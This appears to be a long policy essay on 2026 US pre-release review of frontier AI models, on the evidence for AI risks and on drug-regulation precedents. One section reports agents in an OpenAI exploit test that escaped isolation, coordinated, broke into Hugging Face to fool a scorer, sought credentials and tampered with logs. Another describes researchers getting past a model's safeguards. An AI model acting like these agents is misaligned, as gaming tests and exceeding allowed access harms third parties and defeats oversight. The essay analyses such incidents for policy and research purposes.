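In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' commentary, Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the administration to change course. Whoever finds a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so it matters who gets such a model first. If banks and power companies have it a few weeks before everyone else, they can fix some of their systems before attackers start looking for flaws.

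In May the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that a task force from several agencies would test models before release. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* slightly overstates the change by calling it a "sharp reversal" of the White House's hands-off policy. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 had already recommended testing frontier models for national security dangers, and Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The government made a larger change in June, when it began to delay releases.

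Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject later in May. The draft would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 90 days before its wider release (Gizmodo, *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*). He called off the signing after technology executives had gathered at the White House, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's note to its clients. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days.

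### What the order provides for

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials, including the president's science adviser, but doesn't need their agreement.

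A developer can ask whether a model it is still building falls into this category. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early so they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days of access end when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners. Breaking Defense (2026) described this as access for 30 days before publication, but the order doesn't specify how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

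Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, so officials could still restrict a model under another law. Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already had.

On paper, the order demands less than any of the duties on the scale from a published plan to a ban, because a developer can decline to take part. The classified threshold determines which models the government may examine, but the order sets no standard for passing or failing the review.

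The order also does not address most of the AI safety movement's concerns. It does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or bias. Its other sections deal with hacking too, for example by directing the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

### The controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

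At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that applied export controls to both models. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

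The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing Fable gave no protection against what Amazon had demonstrated, since an attacker could have used a model that was still on sale. However, Anthropic is not a neutral source, and the government may have had reasons it did not share with the company.

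Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That rate offers less protection than it suggests, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few responses that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, which hinders ordinary programmers.

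On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Other developers could not tell from this what requirements their own models would have to meet.

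When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. It said some of these commitments continued earlier work, but it was in a poor position to refuse because its main product had just been off the market.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June. Instead, it released the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said officials had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress.

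The framework that the June order had called for did not exist yet. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The next day officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

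*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who had attended briefings. The framework covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It doesn't cover open models.

Excluding open models is odd if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, since developers cannot withdraw these models once they are released. The exclusion makes more sense if it reflects what the government could get companies to accept. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces". Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models, are not trying to win its favor.

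Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued for it on 1 September. The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) thought the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for a narrowed version of the request. The records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government claimed that disclosure could gravely damage national security and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. The government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy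 in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November, and there has been no sign of its publication since.

Of the 30 records the government lists as withheld, 28 are messages in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The first is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch, so officials were approving customers more than a month before they finished the framework for doing so. The last is dated 17 September, so the practice continued after the dispute over Fable ended.

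### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, calls the result de facto licensing, meaning that it works like licensing without a law establishing it. He made the argument in the think tank's article and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare. He grants that no single step amounts to a licensing regime, but argues that the government now sets the standard for powerful models, influences who gets them early and decides when companies may release them, which is roughly what a licensing authority does.

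Conner thinks companies comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic. He considers the controls on Fable and Mythos an implicit threat against every future frontier model. OpenAI limited its launch exactly two weeks after those controls.

The administration describes its system as a "voluntary framework". In the June order, it speaks of "working collaboratively with the private sector" and promises not to stifle innovation with burdensome regulation. "Voluntary" is legally accurate, since no published rule required OpenAI to ask for clearance. The company could have released GPT-5.6 and waited to see what the government did.

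The timing supports Conner but doesn't show why OpenAI agreed. OpenAI might have wanted to give defenders a head start, or to stay on good terms with a large customer. But Altman's disappointment suggests that the company would not have chosen the delay, and a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product is hard to treat as optional. "De facto licensing" is a fair name for what happened to GPT-5.6, but it is less accurate for the framework as a whole, which is voluntary and leaves out open models.

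Conner worries more about abuse. He imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. He also imagines a president blocking one company's model and approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested, or secretly demanding changes to a model's answers. He doesn't claim that any of this has happened, but he points out that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that restricted how it could use their technology.

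Libertarians have long warned that officials can use vague licensing rules against firms they dislike. Here the warning came largely from people who want more AI regulation than libertarians do, though Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published. Secrecy also helps the largest companies, which have read the rules. Open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview, and much of the industry doesn't know the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, as Fortune (2026) reported. Start-ups that haven't seen the thresholds can't design products to stay below them.

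There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review, and detailed results might show attackers which model to use. But these risks don't justify hiding how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

### Safety movement, national security or executive power

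The episode could be read as a victory for the AI safety movement, whose members had for years asked governments to test frontier models before release. Anthropic, the developer closest to the movement, announced the abilities that alarmed officials, and says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as the government developed the order's approach. The Commerce Department's testing centre, the former AI Safety Institute, helped test Fable's safeguards.

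The rest of the record does not fit this reading well. The order covers hacking but none of the movement's other concerns, and the framework exempts open models, which many safety advocates consider the hardest to control. Anthropic was the first company to lose access to its own market. Eight months earlier, David Sacks had accused it of using fear to capture its regulators, but a company in control of its regulators would not have had to switch off its best models. According to Anthropic, researchers at the testing centre, formerly the safety institute, found Fable's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which favoured releasing the model.

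The review could also be ordinary national security practice. The NSA administers the threshold, the order is mostly about defending computer networks, and governments have restricted exports of sensitive technology for decades, including encryption software in the 1990s. Giving defenders early access also resembles a common practice among security researchers, who privately tell a software company about a flaw and give it time to release a fix before they publish. Conner himself accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

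But export controls normally keep a technology from foreigners, and these also took a product away from Americans. That was partly an accident, because Anthropic couldn't check nationality. A more serious problem is that a controlled export normally has some ability that foreigners can't easily get elsewhere. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's report had not shown that the product had such an ability.

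The third possibility is that the president's officials simply used the power they had. No statute created the review, and they restricted GPT-5.6 before finishing a framework. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the testing centre to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The hostility between the administration and Anthropic also gives reason to suspect retaliation. The main evidence against this is that OpenAI faced a restriction of its own within two weeks and Anthropic's models were back on sale by July.

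National security best explains why the government acted, since both the order and what prompted it concerned hacking. The government acted mainly through executive discretion. The safety movement gave a warning and provided some of the testers, but there is little evidence that the policy came from it. An administration that rejected the movement's ideology arrived at something similar after seeing a specific danger, which counts against the idea that a demand to check models before release must come from that ideology.

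### How the system compares with strong precaution

The June order doesn't put the burden of proof on developers, as a strongly precautionary rule would, and Anthropic released Fable without having to prove it was safe enough. Once the government intervened, however, the burden shifted to the developers, and for weeks they were in much the same position as a drug company waiting for approval. Officials withdrew Fable because of one report, and it stayed off the market until Anthropic had satisfied them. GPT-5.6's developer also had to satisfy them before launching it broadly.

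AI developers were worse off than drug companies in one respect. A drug company can read the standard it has to meet, as a developer could under the affirmative safety proposal. In 2026 nobody outside the government could read the threshold for review, and no published document described the standard for release. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a narrow flaw in its safeguards would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no company knows how to prevent such flaws entirely. The directive came close to treating the possibility of misuse as enough reason to restrict a model, which is the version of precaution that critics such as Adam Thierer fear most.

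Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a standard for judging these flaws. The standard would score each flaw on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Amazon's technique would score very low on the first point. The companies would be writing the test for their own products, though the government has not yet published a better one.

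Limiting access to GPT-5.6 for twelve days may still have been justified to let defenders repair their systems, but outsiders can't tell without knowing how many flaws the partners found and fixed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence, and that objection also applies to the review.

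Appeal is the weakest part of the system. The June order includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and no statute provides them instead. If the Commerce Department acted under the export control law of 2018, as seems likely, a company could not use the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's decision, because Congress exempted most such decisions from it. Customers have even less recourse. In a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026), the company Legion told the court that it could lose the models it builds on "without notice, without disclosed criteria, and without any process for restoration".

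Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's description of an extraordinary intervention fits this case well. The government acted to prevent a harm that had not happened, burdened people who had done nothing wrong and bypassed Congress.

Both Anthropic and Conner therefore want Congress to write rules. Anthropic said on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it had to disclose the restriction and courts, and possibly Congress, could overturn it. Thierer's distrust of regulators suggests giving officials no such power. But officials already had export controls and used them, so refusing to pass a licensing law would not by itself prevent another recall.

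## How well the dangers are evidenced

The evidence is good for some of the dangers and poor for others. Many critics think the AI safety movement's whole case rests on about as little evidence as the decision to withdraw Fable in June 2026. Officials relied on a single report for that decision, and Anthropic disputed how much danger the report had revealed. If the critics were right about the whole case, the demand for caution couldn't have come from technical findings, because there would have been hardly any.

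### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who wants governments to regulate applications of AI and leave the models alone, attributes the fear of losing control to three fallacies in *Artificial General Intelligence*:

- Limitless generality is the idea that a machine's intelligence can extend to every kind of task.
- Anthropomorphism means crediting machines with human goals, desires and a wish to survive.
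- Omnipotence is the assumption that superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited physical power.

Mueller also wrote that models had deceived their testers or resisted being switched off only in laboratory experiments, not in deployed systems. This was a reasonable point in 2025. Researchers had set up many of those experiments to provoke bad behaviour, so the results showed how models could misbehave but not how often they would in ordinary use.

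Some people make these mistakes, but a person can worry about control without making any of them. Olle Häggström's argument that a capable system would resist being switched off requires only that the system has a goal and can work out what would stop it from achieving that goal. A chess program, for example, protects its king without wanting to live. A system that was good at breaking into computers could also do a great deal of damage even if it was bad at most other things.

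### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws by setting tens of thousands of agents to work on problems from a test called ExploitGym. It meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

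ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the way the test requires. The trouble started when agents with these problems looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of making contact, they could produce the correct answer to any problem in the test, but they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had found it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

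METR infers these motives from the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. It used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour, but METR had little time to check the results. The system classified 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 66 as seeking shared infrastructure or login credentials, and 21 as aiming to help the other agents. The agents' instructions were to use only the intended method, and METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board still joined the attack.

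OpenAI did not notice any of this for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The investigation had serious limits. It lasted six working days, and OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says it has marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reviewing.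 These limits are a reason for caution about the agents' motives, but they cast much less doubt on the attack itself, because Hugging Face had published its own account a month earlier, with evidence from its own systems.

### Harm without a plan to take over

OpenAI hadn't deployed the main model in the July incident, so Mueller's statement about deployed systems remains literally true in this case. But the model harmed a real company that had no part in the test, so his distinction between laboratories and deployed systems is little reassurance. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic's agents had also escaped isolated environments to cheat on tasks.

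The agents, however, were only trying to pass a test, and nothing METR found suggests that they sought power for its own sake. When they tampered with the records of their actions, they were almost always trying to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. People could also still stop them. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI later shut down the main model. The incident fell short of loss of control, although for a time nobody knew there was anything to stop.

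Some of the agents' behaviour supports Mueller's warning about anthropomorphism. Several agreed to ruin their own chances on the test so that the others could learn from the result, which agents with a human-like will to survive would be unlikely to do. But this doesn't make the agents any safer, since they didn't need such a will to break into another company's systems.

Their behaviour also fits Häggström's version of the argument fairly well. A system has a reason to keep running only while running serves its goal, and many of the agents that gave up their runs had already concluded they would fail. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials fit too, because access to more computers is useful for almost any goal. People in the AI safety movement had predicted this kind of behaviour years before any system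 was capable of it, which deserves more credit than explaining it afterwards. They had also predicted much worse, and what happened in July is not evidence for that.

The attack also showed a limit of testing. The rule of three holds only if failures are independent, but in this attack one agent posted a discovery and hundreds used it within hours. Even if OpenAI had run thousands of trials with agents working alone and seen no failures, it would have learned very little about what the agents would do once they could talk to each other.

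A duty to prove safety before release would probably not have prevented the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to sell, so there was no release to approve. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model that the Trump administration cleared for a broad launch on 8 July, the day the message board appeared. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test, so a review of the product with its safeguards on would have missed the problem. The EU's exemption for research before release could leave the same gap. The best evidence of dangerous behaviour so far therefore supports rules on how companies contain and monitor their models during development much more than it supports the prior approval that critics accuse the movement of wanting.

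### Help with biological weapons

Researchers can study misuse without waiting for a crime by giving people a model and testing whether it helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

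Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in versions without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people using AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

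This is reassuring, but the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes in either group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

There were also signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In the AI group, 69% kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial counts strongly against the idea that a chatbot of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a virologist, but it doesn't rule out enough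 help to worry a biosecurity official. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and combine the steps, none of which the participants had to do.

The trial is also useful evidence about the movement. One of the trial's senior authors works at METR, and an alarming result would have helped the case for restrictions. But the team had registered its main measure of success in advance, so it couldn't switch to a more frightening one, and it published a result that critics can quote.

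Its main weakness now is age, because the trial ended in August 2025 and developers had already released newer models by the time the paper came out six months later. For those models, the public mostly has the developers' own judgements, published in documents called system cards. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had defended SB 1047, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability beforehand.

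Anthropic can treat a model as having reached a threshold without proving the danger. In May 2025 it put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. Opus 4 was later one of the models in Hong and colleagues' trial, where people with AI did no better on the main measure than people without it. That result doesn't make the decision wrong, since the trial might have missed a real effect and Anthropic had to decide before it took place. But the decision was a precaution, so it doesn't show that the model was dangerous.

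Mowshowitz's doubt has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that models got sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how predictable such jumps are. A well-run trial on one generation of models is therefore weak evidence about the next, whether its result is reassuring or alarming.

### What AI researchers expect

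No trial can test the risk of human extinction, so people on both sides appeal to expert opinion. The most cited source is a series of surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, from 2024. Alexander reports that over half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and that 72% wanted more priority for safety research, and uses the survey to argue that worry about AI isn't confined to the companies.

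The wording is broader than "extinction". The survey asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a respondent who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines would count as expecting the catastrophe. In 2023, when the questions were nearly identical, the researchers divided respondents at random among three versions:

| What the respondents estimated (2023) | Median answer |
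|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause the catastrophe | 5% |
| The chance that they cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |

These answers are inconsistent, because an inability to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI might cause the catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. AI Impacts says the finding holds across the different wordings, which is true in the sense that every median was at least 5%. But if changing the wording can double the answer, the numbers are impressions too rough to use in calculating acceptable risk.

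Self-selection is another problem. Only 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The effect can be large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of around 50% to a similar question put to the audience of a Harvard event about AI and extinction.

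*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10%. The response rate was 15%, so the share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if nobody who didn't reply would have put the chance above 10%, to over 90%, if all of them would have. Even 6% would be more than a thousand published AI researchers, too many for the worry to belong only to a small sect.

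Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the researchers paid people to take part, and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts alone can't have produced that figure.

That last check answers the objection about self-selection but raises a more serious one. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may be what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Skill at building models doesn't make someone good at forecasting how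 those models will affect the world. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and defends them mainly as a correction to the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried.

### Bias in hiring

The evidence on bias is much more direct. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues asked five widely used models to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' apparent sex and race at random, so any systematic difference between groups' scores had to come from the model's response to those traits. The models scored women higher than similarly qualified men, but scored black men lower than similarly qualified white men. At a typical cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

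Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of even half a percentage point between two groups of 90,000 résumés. In the biology trial, which had only 77 people in each group, a gap of seven points could easily be luck. An and colleagues could also run their test without hurting anybody, and another team can repeat it on any new model in a few days. But developers have since replaced all five models, so the exact figures are out of date. Employers may also use a model differently from the test, for example by asking it to compare applicants with one another.

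People on the left and the right can both find something to object to in this result, which makes it harder to dismiss concern about bias as only left-wing ideology. The result also shows that the different worries about AI rest on largely separate research. If the extinction surveys turned out to be worthless, the résumé scores would be unaffected, and a perfectly fair hiring program would not be evidence about whether agents will attack another company.

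### Measured risk and acceptable risk

Even a precise measurement of bias leaves a decision to make. Suppose a bank uses a program to predict which loan applicants will default. Two groups have 100 applicants each, and 50 in the first and 20 in the second would in fact default.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Refused by the program | 50 | 20 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 40 | 16 |
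| Refused, but would have repaid | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program catches 80% of the defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it refuses in each would have defaulted. But it is four times as likely to refuse a reliable customer in the first group. As long as the groups default at different rates, no imperfect program can make all three figures equal across them. A statistician can show the bank what each choice would cost and whom it would hurt, but can't tell it which kind of equality matters most.

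The same is true of biological weapons. Two officials might both accept Hong and colleagues' best estimate, that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task. One wants the model on sale because thousands of students would learn faster, while the other thinks of the one person in a million who wants to start an epidemic. A larger trial would narrow the range around that estimate. If the true figure turned out to be 1.0, their disagreement would end, but if it stayed at 1.4, they would still disagree about whether the help was worth the danger.

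Experts have no special authority on whether the risks of AI justify slowing its development, although surveys often mix that question with the technical one of how large the risks are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. Their knowledge of the technology is a good reason to listen to them. But favouring a slowdown also involves weighing the cures and wealth that a delay might prevent, and researchers' opinions on that deserve no more weight than patients' opinions.

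It also matters who makes the decision. In July OpenAI decided by itself that it was safe enough to run tens of thousands of agents with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Hugging Face, which bore much of the damage, had no say. Such decisions also affect what gets measured. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although both are factual questions that researchers could investigate.

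## What prior approval has cost and saved in other fields

Both sides of the AI debate cite evidence from older industries, most often drugs. Defenders of prior approval cite thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in the late 1950s and early 1960s but was not then on sale in the United States. Critics cite the useful medicines that approval rules have delayed or prevented. These examples concern different laws, so they conflict less than they seem to.

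### Thalidomide and the law of 1938

From 1938, an American company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had 60 days to object, extendable to 180, and if it did nothing the company could sell the drug. In 1960 the application for thalidomide went to the reviewer Frances Kelsey, who found that the company's studies were incomplete and did not support its claims, according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. She kept asking for more. Thalidomide came off the German market in November 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects, and the American company withdrew its application four months later.

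Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed unborn children when she first held it back. She didn't need to, because the company had to prove the drug was safe. If the FDA had needed to prove it dangerous, the agency would have failed, and American doctors could have prescribed thalidomide for most of 1961.

Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children in 46 countries, but the official American count is 17. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* credits Kelsey with saving "perhaps thousands" from death or lifelong disability. A rough calculation makes that plausible. Britain had about 2,000 affected births in less than four years of sales. The United States had about three and a half times as many people, so a year of sales at the British rate would have led to almost 2,000 more affected births there.

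The approval rule did not protect everyone. Scientific American reports that while the application was pending, the company sent pills to more than 1,200 American doctors for trials with little oversight. According to the survivors' group US Thalidomide, nine of the 17 mothers had taken samples from American companies, and the other eight said they had obtained the drug abroad. The group adds that FDA records suggest officials never counted dozens of other children. The injuries from samples happened during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face did in 2026, so a rule about release could not have prevented them.

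The United States was also lucky. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* calls it "a stroke of luck" that Kelsey got the application, since a less stubborn reviewer might have let the drug through. Her delay helped largely because other countries were already selling thalidomide, and the evidence of harm came from them. If every country had waited, the risk of birth defects might have remained unknown until one of them began selling the drug.

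### What the stricter law of 1962 cost

Thalidomide helped persuade Congress to tighten a law that had just kept the drug off the US market. The 1962 amendments removed the FDA's deadline for blocking a new drug, gave the agency control over trials on patients and required companies to show that a drug was effective as well as safe.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reported that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active chemicals a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the 1962 law passed, so the economist Sam Peltzman needed to separate the law's effect from other causes. He built a statistical model from 1948 to 1962 data on the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model matched the earlier fall,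 but it predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced.

Fifteen years is a short period for such a model, but a comparison with Britain also suggests a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Britain started its own safety reviews in 1964 but did not require proof of effectiveness.

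Losing these drugs would have been a benefit if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors, sales of a new drug would fall as doctors found out. Sales hardly fell, and new chemicals introduced in 1960–62 had an average of 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He therefore judged that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs. He estimated that they lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from the drugs the law kept off the market. After allowing for the waste avoided and for weaker price competition, he compared the law's net cost to a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion Americans spent on drugs each year.

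Peltzman's calculation depends on doctors learning from experience. But many illnesses improve without treatment, so a useless drug can keep a good reputation for years. The FDA later reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Many of the ineffective products were combinations of older ingredients, a type of product he mostly left out of his estimate.

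Peltzman's own evidence also suggests that the law screened out some poor drugs. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to count drugs that might be ineffective, or no better than a cheaper alternative, and found 16 among 80 new chemicals from 1960–62 and nine among 94 from 1964–70. Chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. He argued that even if the law had eliminated all such waste, the savings would have been smaller than the loss from missing drugs. Drug policymakers were not persuaded, and the political scientist David Seidman described an "exceedingly chilly reception" for attempts to weigh the costs and benefits of drug regulation.

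Critics of AI regulation who use the study against proof of safety face a larger problem, because the 41.5 new drugs a year appeared under a law that already required such proof. Peltzman measured the cost of adding proof of effectiveness, removing the deadline and regulating clinical trials. Most proposals for frontier AI do not ask developers to show that a model is useful, although the open letter of March 2023 did call for confidence that a system's effects would be positive.

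The missing deadline is more relevant to AI. An official who can always ask for another month of data never has to refuse an application or defend a refusal. But an authority that requires approval can also work quickly. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later study, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### Apps and Europe's privacy law

A rule can be expensive even if it doesn't require permission to release a product. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts how companies use personal data. Anyone may publish an app, but a company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue, whichever is larger.

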